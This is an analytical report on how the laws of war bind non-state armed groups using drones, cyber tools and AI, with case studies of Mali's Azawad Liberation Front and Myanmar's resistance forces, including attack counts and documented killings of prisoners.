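# Governing drones, cyber tools and AI held by armed groups that claim to obey the law

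## Armed groups, the law that binds them, and what a claim of compliance is

A non-state armed group is an organised group that uses force and does not belong to a state's armed forces. Familiar examples are separatist armies, resistance movements and insurgencies. Private military companies, collectives of volunteer hackers and transnational ideological movements raise many of the same questions, although the law classifies them differently. Over the past few years, groups of all these kinds have acquired armed drones, tools for breaking into computer networks, and artificial intelligence (AI) software that steers aircraft, recognises objects or writes code, all of which only states had before. Many also say that they respect international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, which limit how warring parties may fight and protect people who are not fighting. Others point to a government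 contract or a licence. A claim of compliance is any public statement, pledge, code, contract or licence by which a group presents its use of force as lawful.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that visits detainees, brings aid and promotes IHL in wartime, asks its delegations every year which armed groups they must take into account in their work. Bamber-Zryd's *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (2025) reports more than 380 such groups, of which more than 130 were legally parties to an armed conflict. About 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. The ICRC was in contact with 64 per cent of all the groups and 82 per cent of the parties to conflicts. A press release the following month, ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025), gave a contact rate of around three-quarters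 but did not make clear whether this referred to all the groups or only the parties to conflicts.

These are working counts by field staff, and the totals depend on how groups are counted. The ICRC listed 605 groups in 2021, according to *Engaging armed groups at the International Committee of the Red Cross*, and over 450 in 2024. Bamber-Zryd attributes the latest fall mainly to changes in counting, the ICRC's reduced resources and mergers among groups. In the 2025 survey, about 90 per cent of groups use infantry weapons and explosives, roughly a third have missiles or artillery, and 12 per cent use aerial weapons such as drones, or about 45 groups if the percentage covers the whole list. The ICRC published no figure for AI.

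### When violence becomes an armed conflict

IHL applies only when violence reaches the threshold of armed conflict. Riots, gang shootings and isolated bombings fall below it, so the police and ordinary courts handle them under domestic law and human rights law.

The test for a non-international armed conflict comes from the Tadić decision of October 1995. The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to define armed conflict to decide whether the tribunal could try Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that a non-international conflict exists wherever there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups within a state. *Armed conflict*, an entry in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor body, contains this wording. Later judgments drew two conditions from it, organisation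 and intensity, and the ICRC accepts no others in its 2024 opinion paper on the definition of armed conflict.

Judges assess a group's organisation by looking for features such as a command structure with disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, the ability to plan and supply operations, and the ability to speak with one voice, for example in ceasefire talks. No single feature is essential. Judges assess intensity by the number and length of the clashes, the weapons used, the casualties, the destruction, the number of civilians fleeing, and whether the UN Security Council has become involved. A rougher sign, given in ICRC's *Non international armed conflict*, is that the government has to use its military against the insurgents because the police are no longer enough.

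So a group does not cross the threshold of armed conflict just by acquiring a drone. The law sets no minimum duration, but the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be intense enough. A campaign of strikes against an organised opponent does count, even if the opponent never fires back. Where outsiders cannot see into a group, a run of coordinated attacks is some evidence that it has commanders, supplies and training, but the group must still be organised and the fighting intense enough. The group's motive does not affect the classification, but foreign backing can. If a state arms and finances a group that is fighting another state, and also helps to plan its operations, the law may treat the fighting as a war between the two states.

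### What the law requires of a group that never signed it

Common Article 3, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, binds "each Party to the conflict", including rebels. It protects people who take no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have laid down their arms or are out of action because of wounds, sickness or detention. The parties must treat them humanely and without discrimination. The article forbids murder, torture, mutilation, hostage-taking, humiliating treatment and punishment without a fair trial before a properly constituted court. It also requires the parties to care for the wounded and sick.

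Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, sets more rules but covers fewer wars. It applies only on the territory of a state that has joined it, and only to fighting between that state's own forces and an armed group, not between two armed groups. The group must have a responsible command and hold enough territory to sustain operations and carry out the Protocol's rules. The Protocol bans attacks on civilians, terrorising the population, starvation as a method of combat, pillage and the recruitment of children under fifteen, and it protects hospitals and medical staff.

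Neither text contains much about choosing a target. Customary law fills most of that gap with rules that come from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. These rules bind without any signature, and ICRC's *Treaties and customary law* cites the organisation's large study cataloguing them. Anyone with an armed drone needs to follow at least three: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

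Suppose a rebel unit wants to use a small armed drone to attack an army fuel lorry parked beside a village market. Distinction means that the operator may aim at the lorry, which is a military objective, but never at the traders or their stalls. The operator must hold fire until able to tell the army's lorry from a trader's. Proportionality means that the operator may not attack even the army's lorry if doing so would probably cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage out of proportion to the military advantage of destroying it. Precautions are practical steps such as checking the camera picture again, waiting until the market closes or the lorry drives on, and calling off the attack if children come into view. An army officer planning to strike a rebel lorry has the same three duties.

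### Why it binds them

Rebel groups cannot join the Geneva Conventions because only states can. Lawyers agree that the rules still bind these groups but disagree about why. Kleffner (2011), in *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups*, tested five explanations and found a weakness in each.

A court judging a rebel will probably reason that the law binds him through the state. A government can legislate for everyone under its authority, so a treaty it accepts also binds rebels. The main advantage of this argument is that both sides have the same rules. But a rebel has taken up arms because he rejects the government's authority, so the argument is unlikely to persuade him. Vietnam's National Liberation Front asserted in the 1960s that treaties others had subscribed to did not bind it. The argument also does not cover a foreign volunteer whose home state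 never ratified Protocol II, unless the power to legislate rests on territory rather than nationality.

Another explanation is that IHL binds armed groups through their individual members. War-crimes trials have long shown that it binds each person, whether soldier, rebel or civilian. Kleffner finds this too narrow because some duties belong to the group. No single fighter can set up a proper court before punishing anyone or, as Protocol II requires, provide education for children. The individual approach is still useful where there is hardly a group at all, as with many volunteer hackers.

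Some lawyers instead base a group's obligations on what the group is. One argument is that a group that governs territory and hopes to become the state takes on a government's obligations. This works for a disciplined separatist movement but not for a band that prefers to prolong the disorder because it profits from it. Another argument treats a sufficiently organised group as a legal person in international law, bound by customary rules, as a UN commission of inquiry on Darfur did in 2005. Kleffner objects that this is circular: the group has duties because it is a legal person, and it is a legal person because it has duties. This approach also does not cover treaty rules that have not become custom.

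The remaining explanation is that armed groups are bound by the rules they consent to. Groups often accept rules in writing, and Kleffner counted at least 41 that had signed humanitarian pledges on landmines or child soldiers in the decade to 2011. If consent were the only basis, though, a group could escape a treaty rule by withholding it, and when a movement splits it may be hard to find anyone who can sign for the whole. Kleffner still thinks consent encourages compliance in a way the other explanations do not, because a group finds it harder to disown a rule it has accepted. He in effect advises choosing the explanation that suits the purpose. Courts can treat a group as bound through the state, while organisations that want to change a group's behaviour during a war do better to appeal to its ambitions, its standing and the commitments it has made.

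None of this puts in doubt that armed groups must obey the laws of war, whether or not they have promised to. A promise to obey therefore mostly repeats what a group already owes. It adds something in law where the promise goes further than the existing rules, as a total ban on anti-personnel mines does in a country outside the mine-ban treaty.

### Equal duties, and no right to fight

IHL gives a government and its rebels the same duties, regardless of which has the better cause, but it does not give them the same legal status. In a war between states, a captured soldier becomes a prisoner of war, and the enemy may not put him on trial merely for having fought. Rebels in a non-international conflict have no such immunity. *Armed Group Trials and the Judicial Monopoly of the State* (Jöbstl, 2026) describes international law as "neutral" towards rebellion, while domestic law may punish any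 part in it as treason or terrorism. This is the usual situation in war today, since by Jöbstl's count non-international conflicts outnumbered wars between states by about ten to one in mid-2024.

The rebel who destroys the fuel lorry and harms no civilian has therefore complied with IHL but may still go to prison for the attack. The ICRC's 2016 commentary, as quoted in *Contorting Common Article 3*, accepts that states may prosecute non-state fighters under domestic law even for acts that humanitarian law does not forbid. Governments insisted on this in 1949 because they feared that any rules for rebels would give rebels legitimacy. They obtained a sentence in Common Article 3 stating that applying it does not change the legal status of the parties. Protocol II softens this position a little with a request that the authorities grant the widest possible amnesty once the fighting ends.

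Additional Protocol I, the companion treaty for international wars, contains a very narrow exception for peoples fighting colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes. It covers them only if the state they are fighting has joined the treaty and their representatives formally declare that they will apply it.

Fighters therefore have little legal incentive to comply, since they face the same treason charge whether or not they obey IHL. The benefits a group can hope for are mostly political, and Jöbstl notes that secessionist movements have the most to gain because they need other states to recognise them. A terrorist listing makes dealing with a group an offence or a sanctions breach, but it does not change the group's duties under IHL. In Bamber-Zryd's survey, 26 per cent of armed groups were on a domestic terrorist list in the country where they operate, and those listings obstructed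 the ICRC's contact with 18 per cent of all groups.

### Rebels, companies, hackers and movements

States wrote the law of internal conflict with rebel forces in mind, and it easily covers a separatist army with commanders and sustained operations. It fits alliances less well. The ICRC takes two positions on alliances that go beyond Tadić. It argues that when several groups run joint operations or share rules of engagement, their violence counts together towards the threshold for armed conflict. It also argues that a group that pools its forces with a side in an existing war becomes a party to that war.

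A private military and security company sells armed force, military training, intelligence or protection. Its legal status depends on what a state has empowered it to do. The ICRC's 2024 paper does not name companies, but its rule on armed groups seems to apply to them too. Under that rule, those whom a state's law empowers to conduct hostilities on its behalf count as part of its armed forces when lawyers classify the conflict. On that reading, a firm that flies attack drones for a government under such a law counts as part of that government's armed forces. Without that authority, and outside any command responsible to the state, its staff are in principle civilians, who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A licence to sell security services abroad does not by itself empower anyone to conduct hostilities.

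Volunteer hackers usually lack the organisation required of an armed group. Bamber-Zryd reports that dozens of civilian hacker groups, possibly more than a hundred, take part in current conflicts, especially wars between states, and that they often target banks, transport and essential services. An online channel in which strangers pick targets from a shared list has no command structure or means of discipline. Intensity is also hard to establish, because its usual indicators are casualties, destruction and people fleeing. The ICRC considers it unsettled whether an operation that only disrupts digital systems can start an armed conflict even between states, where the threshold is much lower. Most of these hackers are therefore civilians, but IHL can still bind them as individuals when their actions form part of a war, and domestic law on computer crime always applies to them.

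An ideological movement is not in itself a party to an armed conflict. The ICRC rejects the idea of a single worldwide conflict between a state and a movement, because the law of internal conflict applies to the territory where the fighting takes place, with a small allowance for spillover into a neighbouring country. Groups do not become one party by sharing an ideology or an enemy. According to the legal scholar Tilman Rodenhäuser, a party must be a collective entity, be capable of sufficiently intense violence, and have internal structures that can secure respect for basic humanitarian rules. A movement's branch in one country may meet these criteria while the movement's sympathisers elsewhere are ordinary criminal suspects. A pledge made in the name of the whole movement may therefore bind nobody in particular.

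### The forms of a claim, and who checks them

| Form | What it is | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | A statement by a group's leaders that it accepts IHL, or one part of it | Nobody, unless the group lets an outside organisation in |
| Code of conduct | A group's own rules for its members | The group's commanders or courts, if it has any |
| Special agreement | A deal between the warring parties to apply further rules | The other party, or a monitor that the agreement names |
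| Deed of Commitment | A signed humanitarian pledge made through the organisation Geneva Call | Geneva Call |
| Company code | Rules that a firm adopts for its staff or accepts from an industry body | The firm, or the industry body |
| Government contract | The terms on which a state hires a firm | The government that is the client |
| Licence | An authority's permission to provide or export a service | The licensing authority |

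Special agreements have the strongest legal basis, since Common Article 3 urges the parties to make them. *Binding the unbound* (Bagheri, 2026) examines the difficulties states face in negotiating these agreements and treats it as an open question whether armed groups have the legal capacity to make them with states. In Darfur, two rebel movements agreed with the Sudanese government to comply with humanitarian law, and the UN commission of inquiry relied on those agreements as evidence that the movements had accepted the rules.

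Codes of conduct depend on internal discipline, which many groups can enforce only through their commanders. According to a dataset that Jöbstl cites, 85 of 466 armed groups active between 1946 and 2017 (about 18 per cent) had courts or some other formal judiciary.

Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, comes closest to regular outside checking. It collects Deeds of Commitment and unilateral declarations from armed groups, trains fighters and then monitors what happens. According to its *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts*, in 2025 Geneva Call dealt with 186 armed groups, obtained fifteen new written commitments in six countries and carried out nine comprehensive reviews of existing ones, on top of routine monitoring. It also held eight confidential sessions in which it put its evidence to the groups, but it has no power to punish anyone. The ICRC works in a similar way and raised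 specific protection concerns with 106 groups in 2025, also in confidence. An outsider who wants to know whether a group has kept its word therefore learns little from either organisation.

Whoever checks a company's compliance often has a stake in the result. A government that hires a firm to fight for it has little reason to look for the firm's violations. A licensing authority may be more detached, but it decides whether the firm may sell a service and may never examine a particular strike.

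Courts occasionally rule on a claim of compliance. Haisam Sakhanh, a Syrian refugee in Sweden, had taken part in executing seven captured soldiers as a member of an opposition group. He argued that he had carried out the sentence of a legitimate court after a fair trial. The Stockholm District Court accepted that insurgents may set up courts, but found that this one was neither independent nor impartial, and sentenced him to life in prison.

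### A scale of AI use

Reports of "AI drones" run together software of very different kinds. Five uses are worth keeping apart:

1. Flight stabilisation keeps a drone level and holds its position in wind. It is ordinary automatic control, common in consumer models, and usually involves nothing that an engineer would call AI. A person flies the aircraft and chooses the target.
2. Target lock keeps a drone on an object that its operator has already chosen, even if the object moves or the radio link fails.
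3. Target recognition picks out objects in a camera picture and labels them, for example as a vehicle or a person. The operator decides what to do about them.
4. Chatbots and coding agents are general-purpose AI models that answer questions, translate, draft text, or write and run software. They need no drone, and they matter most for propaganda, planning and cyber operations.
5. An autonomous weapon system, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

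The list runs roughly in order of rising concern, but chatbots and coding agents do not fit that order, because a group can use them heavily and own no weapon more advanced than a rifle. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, on military AI, singles out three applications as especially risky: autonomous weapon systems, systems that support military decisions, and AI in cyber operations. Target recognition counts as decision support when a person acts on the label, and a chatbot can too if a commander relies on its answers.

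With target lock, a human being has judged that the fuel lorry is the army's and that the market is far enough away. The last precaution may be lost, however, because an operator who has lost the link cannot call the drone back when children appear. With target recognition, the operator still decides, but the software has shaped the choice, and the ICRC warns that people rely too heavily on what such systems tell them. With an autonomous weapon system, nobody looks at that lorry before the attack, so whoever switched the system on had to judge beforehand what it was likely to meet. The technical step between the last two can be small. Software that proposes targets to an operator becomes part of an autonomous weapon once the system can attack without the operator's approval, and the two may look the same from the ground.

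## The Azawad Liberation Front: a separatist army with a drone unit

The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA, after its French name) is an armed coalition of mostly Tuareg groups that wants independence for northern Mali, which it calls Azawad. One of its predecessors, the National Movement for the Liberation of Azawad (MNLA), declared the region independent in April 2012, but no state recognised it. The separatists have used their present name since the end of 2024. They are fighting Mali's military government and the Russians who support it. The first Russians came from the Wagner mercenary company. Africa Corps, a paramilitary force of the Russian defence ministry, later took over Wagner's role and many of its men.

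The front easily qualifies in law as an organised armed group. It has a spokesman, a named drone unit and, since April 2026, territory around the northern town of Kidal. Common Article 3 binds it, and Protocol II probably does too, since Mali has joined that treaty and the front now holds territory. The front took Kidal together with Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. The two groups have been allies since 2025, which complicates almost every question about the front's conduct.

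### The Ukrainian training

Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, the front's spokesman, told Reuters that Ukrainians trained the separatists to use drones in 2023, on a 30-day course outside Mali. In *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) date the course to about ten months before the group's first drone attack in July 2024. They could not establish who from Ukraine had helped. Ukraine's military and intelligence services did not answer their questions, but on 2 November 2026 the foreign ministry in Kyiv rejected accusations from Mali and Niger that Ukraine supports illegal armed groups.

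Similar claims had circulated for two years. In August 2024 Le Monde cited a Tuareg commander who described Ukrainian help with drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian special services train Mali rebels to operate drones, media reports*. At about the same time a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said the rebels had received all the information they needed for a battle that killed dozens of Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border. Mali and Niger broke off relations with Ukraine and, with Burkina Faso, complained to the UN Security Council. When Le Monde reported in October that Ukraine had also supplied drones, Kyiv dismissed the story as a Russian narrative.

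The spokesman was still asking Ukraine for training in September 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel*, which casts some doubt on his account. The account could still be true, because a group that has had one short course may well want another. But the 2023 date rests on one man's recollection, published three years later.

Some 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were later in northern Mali to assist the rebels, according to CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026). One described receiving the picture from a rebel drone over the internet and telling the pilot by radio where to fly (Amoussou, 2026, *Mali : CNN révèle la présence de spécialistes ukrainiens auprès des rebelles touaregs*). Ukrainians also told CNN that they had helped to take Kidal. The front denies that Ukrainians took direct part in its operations. allAfrica's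 *Ukraine Allegedly Supporting Mali Militia* (2026) reports that the German broadcaster DW had not verified CNN's findings and that Ukraine had not confirmed any specific operation.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and every party has an interest in what people believe. The front wants credit for its own victories. Kyiv has opened eight diplomatic missions in Africa since 2023 and would rather not have to explain the rebels' drones to its host governments. Mali and Russia can blame their defeats on Ukraine. Still, the front's spokesman and Ukrainians describing their own work both say that training took place, and the foreign ministry's general denial does not outweigh their accounts. Live guidance during an attack is more serious than training beforehand, because it bears on Ukraine's own responsibility for what the pilot hits.

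The effect of this help is much less certain. An analyst AFP interviewed for eNCA's *From Donbas to the desert* doubted that Kyiv had contributed much. In allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), Sergey Eledinov argues that fifteen specialists cannot raise the fighters' general standard or change the character of the war, and notes that the FLA and JNIM took Kidal together.

It is also unclear where the aircraft come from. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not trace the purchases, but experts told them that the groups buy commercial models costing a few hundred dollars, which smugglers bring into the desert. If the experts are right, the front needed a state's help with skills far more than with hardware.

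### From Tinzaouaten to Gao

The separatists' drone team, "Unit 6", made its first attacks at Tinzaouaten in July 2024, flying explosive drones into Russian and Malian forces. The fullest account of what followed is *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a paper for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. In February 2025 the front attacked Tessalit airport with a larger Chinese surveillance drone adapted for the attack. In June it used an FPV drone, which the pilot steers through its onboard camera, to hit a Russian convoy with an anti-tank warhead. In September and October it targeted the ground stations from which the Malian army controls its Turkish-made Bayraktar drones. All of these were military targets.

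Lyammouri and Milnes date the front's first fibre-optic drones to July 2025. The pilot steers the drone through a thin cable that unwinds behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. On 7 April 2026 two drones reached an army position near Aguelhok even though the defenders reportedly had a jammer, and one exploded. Lyammouri and Milnes think the drones were most likely guided by cable but may have evaded the jamming another way. Denton (2026), in *Rebels Use Ukrainian Drone Tactics to Fight Russians in Mali*, also reported fibre-optic drones in the offensive later that month. These drones remain rare, accounting for under 2 per cent of the attacks on which Lyammouri and Milnes base their model of the current threat.

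The front's most ambitious operation came on 11 March 2026, when it launched about 25 drones in two waves at the military camp beside Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them, most of the first wave, but failed against the second, whose drones carried fragmentation shells. Satellite pictures from the following day show no major damage, and the Malian army reported none. The attack suggests that the front can organise a large drone launch, but gives little evidence that it can cause serious damage.

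News reports called the Gao operation a swarm, and Lyammouri and Milnes use the word too, but only to mean a large coordinated launch. They consider that it meets the least demanding definition, from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, which requires only central control from a ground station or a single lead drone. It does not meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the aircraft to fly autonomously and communicate with one another in the air. According to a post by the journalist Wassim Nasr, 18 pilots flew the 25 drones. Because the drones flew in two waves, each pilot could have flown one at a time. If they did, even "central control" overstates the coordination, and the achievement was getting 18 trained people to launch on schedule.

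Using Ukrainian training data adjusted for Sahelian conditions, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that preparing the attack took 8,600 training hours, about 180 practice drones and some 54 supporting personnel. The estimate depends heavily on how closely the insurgents' training resembled Ukraine's, and nobody has observed the insurgents' training. But if the hours are even roughly right and belong to the pilots, each pilot needed nearly 480. A 30-day course could not provide that many, even at ten hours a day, so much of the learning must have happened later, through practice, combat or further instruction.

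### Two counts of the attacks

Lyammouri and Milnes compiled 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Nigeria, Togo, Cameroon and Benin between 1 September 2023 and 3 July 2026. They fed published reports on each incident into an AI model, which extracted details and flagged inconsistencies for an analyst to review. Where the reports did not give the number of drones or the pilot's skill, they estimated a range from other cases in the region and from Ukrainian data. The "AI" in their title refers to this processing of reports and to the simulation they built on it, in which attackers repeatedly test a site's defences, not to anything aboard a rebel drone.

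The other count, published by Reuters in November 2026, comes from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records individual incidents of political violence. It attributes 187 drone attacks to JNIM from 2023 to mid-November 2026. The total with the FLA and its predecessors is 235 across four West African countries, which leaves 48 for the separatists. ACLED attributes another 15 since 2024 to Islamic State West Africa Province, which mostly fights Nigeria's army.

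The totals of 245 and 235 measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. The first covers every armed group in seven countries and stops in July, while the second covers two allied movements and runs four months longer. ACLED may define an attack more strictly, or the two teams may have worked from different reports. Both counts depend on somebody publicising an attack, and much of the footage comes from the groups themselves, which have little reason to post their misses.

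Sixty-nine per cent of the incidents recorded by Lyammouri and Milnes were attacks on fixed installations such as bases, militia camps and gendarmerie posts. This suggests that the groups often aimed at military targets, but it is a poor test of compliance with IHL because it pools all the groups and does not measure how many civilians the attacks hurt, at those sites or elsewhere.

The attackers also met very little resistance, with dedicated counter-drone defences engaging them in only ten of the 245 cases. Reaching an unprotected building takes less skill than getting through jamming and missiles, so a high success rate in these data would reflect weak defences as much as the rebels' ability.

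### A skilled ally and a busier one

JNIM began drone attacks earlier than the separatists and carries them out far more often. According to ACLED's figures, it has averaged about five a month since its first, compared with fewer than two a month for the separatists since theirs.

| | FLA and its predecessors | JNIM |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded drone attack | July 2024, at Tinzaouaten | September 2023, on a militia in central Mali |
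| Attacks to mid-November 2026 (ACLED) | 48, by subtraction | 187 |
| Characteristic method | FPV drones that crash into the target | Explosives dropped from a drone that can return |
| Most complex operation that Lyammouri and Milnes analyse | About 25 drones in two waves, March 2026 | Drone-and-ground assault across a border, June 2025 |

In JNIM's first armed drone attack, the drone dropped two bombs and neither exploded. The group then spread the method quickly, and by mid-2025 it had used armed drones in Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo. In *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel*, Milnes (2025) knew of no other armed group in Africa that had sustained drone warfare across three countries. Dropping explosives makes frequent attacks easier because the drone can be reused.

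The separatists fly drones less often than JNIM but attempt more difficult operations. Lyammouri and Milnes rank them among the most advanced non-state drone users in the world, and find that JNIM has shown no new capability for over a year. They also find that pilots are improving across the region. Among attacks where they could judge the pilot's skill, the share showing basic flying fell from 71 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, while the share showing advanced flying rose from 3 to 16 per cent. These figures combine all the groups, so they don't show how far the FLA is ahead of JNIM.

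Lyammouri and Milnes describe JNIM as relying increasingly on dropped explosives, but their data end in early July and this description may already be out of date. Analysts told Reuters in November that JNIM had stepped up its kamikaze attacks during 2026. Noude (2026) reports in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* that on 28 September JNIM ambushed a Malian and Russian convoy near Niono, in central Mali, using drones before its fighters moved in, and that at least four Russians died. Eledinov, writing for allAfrica, finds nothing connecting the ambush to the FLA.

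Governments worry most about whether the front has passed on what it learned from Ukrainians. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the training, and Denton found no evidence that Ukraine had helped JNIM itself. But the front and JNIM fight together. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes their attack on several Malian cities on 25 April 2026 as a coordinated joint offensive. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, one armed group has adopted a drone capability as little as two months after another. A state that trains one group in such an alliance has no practical way to stop it from sharing what it learned with the other.

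Supply limits both groups. The front's footage from the whole Kidal operation contains only four drone strike runs, despite the publicity about drones there. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute this to a shortage of pilots, equipment and reliable aircraft. No Sahelian group has access to anything like Ukraine's drone industry, which made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024.

### Software or a steady hand

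Lyammouri and Milnes list six tactics recorded in the region: dropping explosives, crashing FPV drones into targets, fitting those drones with anti-tank warheads, combining drones with a ground assault, launching many drones together, and steering drones by cable. A human pilot can carry out all six with only ordinary flight stabilisation.

The front may also be using target lock. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video in which a quadcopter banks, "locks on to" a Russian vehicle and dives. Lyammouri and Milnes write of operators "adjusting the lock" after a first hit to strike again as the target runs for cover. Either phrase could mean that software was tracking the target, or only that the pilot kept it in the middle of the picture. Lyammouri and Milnes treat the manoeuvre as proof of the operator's skill, which better fits a pilot steering by hand, and neither team identifies any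 tracking program. Many hobbyist camera drones can follow a moving subject, so even a real lock might just be a feature that came with the aircraft.

The available evidence suggests that the front responded to jamming by using fibre-optic drones. Target lock also helps against jamming, but it lets software steer for the last seconds of flight. With a cable, the pilot steers until impact and so can call off an attack until the last moment.

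That control also makes some of the footage harder to excuse. Both the FLA and JNIM have released videos of second and third strikes on people, often wounded, who were trying to reach cover. The pilot has to judge whether a wounded soldier is still fighting or is out of action and therefore protected. Nobody knows how common these strikes are. In their simulation, Lyammouri and Milnes explicitly assume that 30 per cent of successful camera-guided attacks lead to a second strike on the wounded, within a range of 15 to 50 per cent. They expect the practice to grow as pilots improve, since finding and hitting a moving person again takes skill.

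### What the front claims about the law

The front's public case is mainly about its status. Mali's government describes its opponents in the north as terrorists, a label the front rejected in May 2026. A separatist movement that wants recognition has strong reasons to reject it. The label is also more damaging because of the front's partnership with JNIM, which has been on the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list since 2018. The front had announced the partnership in April, presenting both groups as defenders of the people against the military government.

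The MNLA had made a similar appeal to outsiders. When it declared independence in 2012, it promised to respect the borders of neighbouring states and said it adhered fully to the UN Charter. These were the commitments of a would-be state seeking UN membership. The Charter governs relations between states and contains no rules on whom fighters may shoot or how they must treat captives.

The front's rejection of the terrorist label is not a promise about how it will treat prisoners or civilians. An outsider looking for a claim of compliance would want something more specific, such as a public order to spare those who surrender, with a named officer responsible for enforcing it. The front could issue such an order through its existing unit structure.

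The government's record makes it easy for the front to look better by comparison. UN human rights investigators found that Malian troops and foreign military personnel killed more than 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) gathers evidence against the army's claim that its drone strikes are precise and hit only terrorists. But IHL binds each side even when the other violates it.

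### The killings at Tabrichat

On 18 July 2026 the FLA and JNIM ambushed a convoy of Malian soldiers and Africa Corps fighters near Tabrichat, a village in the Gao region. The FLA claimed the ambush in a statement the same day, and JNIM claimed it too. Videos of what happened to some of the soldiers then appeared on social media.

Amnesty International's *Mali* analysed twelve of the videos. In three, at least 19 Malian soldiers walk through the desert with their hands behind their heads. In another, five armed men fire at a group of men on the ground, and a close-up then shows the bodies of the men who had been filmed surrendering. Footage also shows fighters beating and manhandling prisoners. Amnesty International calls the evidence of war crimes irrefutable, and at least for the killings, it is hard to see another explanation. Some of the videos circulated on a Telegram channel associated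 with Wagner, which had a strong interest in publicising them, but that does not change what they show. Killing soldiers who have surrendered violates Common Article 3.

It is less clear who fired. In two videos the attackers' vehicles carry a white flag characteristic of JNIM. That puts JNIM fighters at the scene but does not identify the five gunmen or rule out the involvement of the front, which had claimed the ambush as its own. Amnesty International attributes the crimes to both groups because both claimed the attack, and calls on each to punish the suspects and remove them from its ranks. It also wants the Malian authorities to investigate independently. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights deplored the killings on 23 July and called for accountability.

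Amnesty International's account includes no reply from the front. To be useful, a reply would need to identify the units present and their commanders, and explain what happened to the men in the videos. Handing suspects to a hastily assembled rebel court would not satisfy Common Article 3. Commanders may be criminally liable themselves. The International Criminal Court has been investigating the situation in Mali since 2013, and it keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before Mali's withdrawal from the court takes effect in June 2027.

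The alliance with JNIM would weaken even a sincere pledge on prisoners. The front can discipline its own fighters but cannot give orders to JNIM's, and a soldier who surrenders in a joint ambush could be captured by either group. To make the pledge effective, the front would have to settle before each operation who takes custody of captives, and refuse to fight alongside a partner that kills them.

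## Myanmar's resistance forces: drones built from commercial parts

The Azawad front is a single organisation with one main ally. In Myanmar, by contrast, *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* (Su Mon Thant, 2026) counts more than 3,300 armed groups fighting the military. Some are ethnic armies that have sought autonomy since the 1940s. Most of the others formed after the military overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters.

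Ousted members of parliament, with support from ethnic representatives, set up a rival administration called the National Unity Government (NUG). In May 2021 the NUG founded its own People's Defence Force. The Lieber Institute's *Anything Other Than a Classic NIAC* describes the force as an attempt to build a state army alongside the existing one. The NUG claims to be the lawful government because of the 2020 election, and it has designated the military a terrorist organisation.

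### The attacks on record

Since the coup, Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by non-state armed groups, according to *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first resistance drone attack to December 2021, in the north-western region of Sagaing. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups in over 600 places.

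That figure leaves out much of the heaviest use because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of the battle. Three ethnic armies probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones during Operation 1027, a joint offensive they launched in late 2023, according to Arnold (2026) in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*. Su Mon Thant's total, which includes battles, is 4,704 events for all sides up to October 2025, the most of any country except Ukraine and Russia.

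Resistance groups usually targeted army convoys, checkpoints and fortified camps, but they also attacked major military sites. Kadidal reported in *UAV attack on Myanmar capital part of co-ordinated effort, says official* that on 4 April 2024 they struck an airbase and the military headquarters in the capital, Naypyidaw, with 3D-printed drones made inside the country. The groups claimed to have killed two soldiers, and the military claimed to have shot down seven drones. In November 2024 an attack with 24 drones on two bases at Meiktila damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. The groups spent nearly a year planning it and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack.

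Accounts differ on how much territory the drones won. Su Mon Thant credits them with the capture of more than 90 towns by late 2024. Arnold calls them essential to Operation 1027 but also gives weight to the military's exhaustion after nearly three years of war, the alliance's careful planning, and the artillery it captured. His account is more convincing, because drones can make a garrison's position unbearable, but troops still have to enter the town and hold it.

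The data on harm to civilians are less detailed. Su Mon Thant classes about a tenth of the 3,016 strikes outside battles as deliberate attacks on civilians, with 565 civilian deaths, but does not say which parties were responsible for how many. ACLED had attributed at least 158 civilian deaths to the military's drones by May 2025. The remaining 400 or so deaths may be from the military's strikes in the following months, when it was flying far more drones, or from strikes by other parties.

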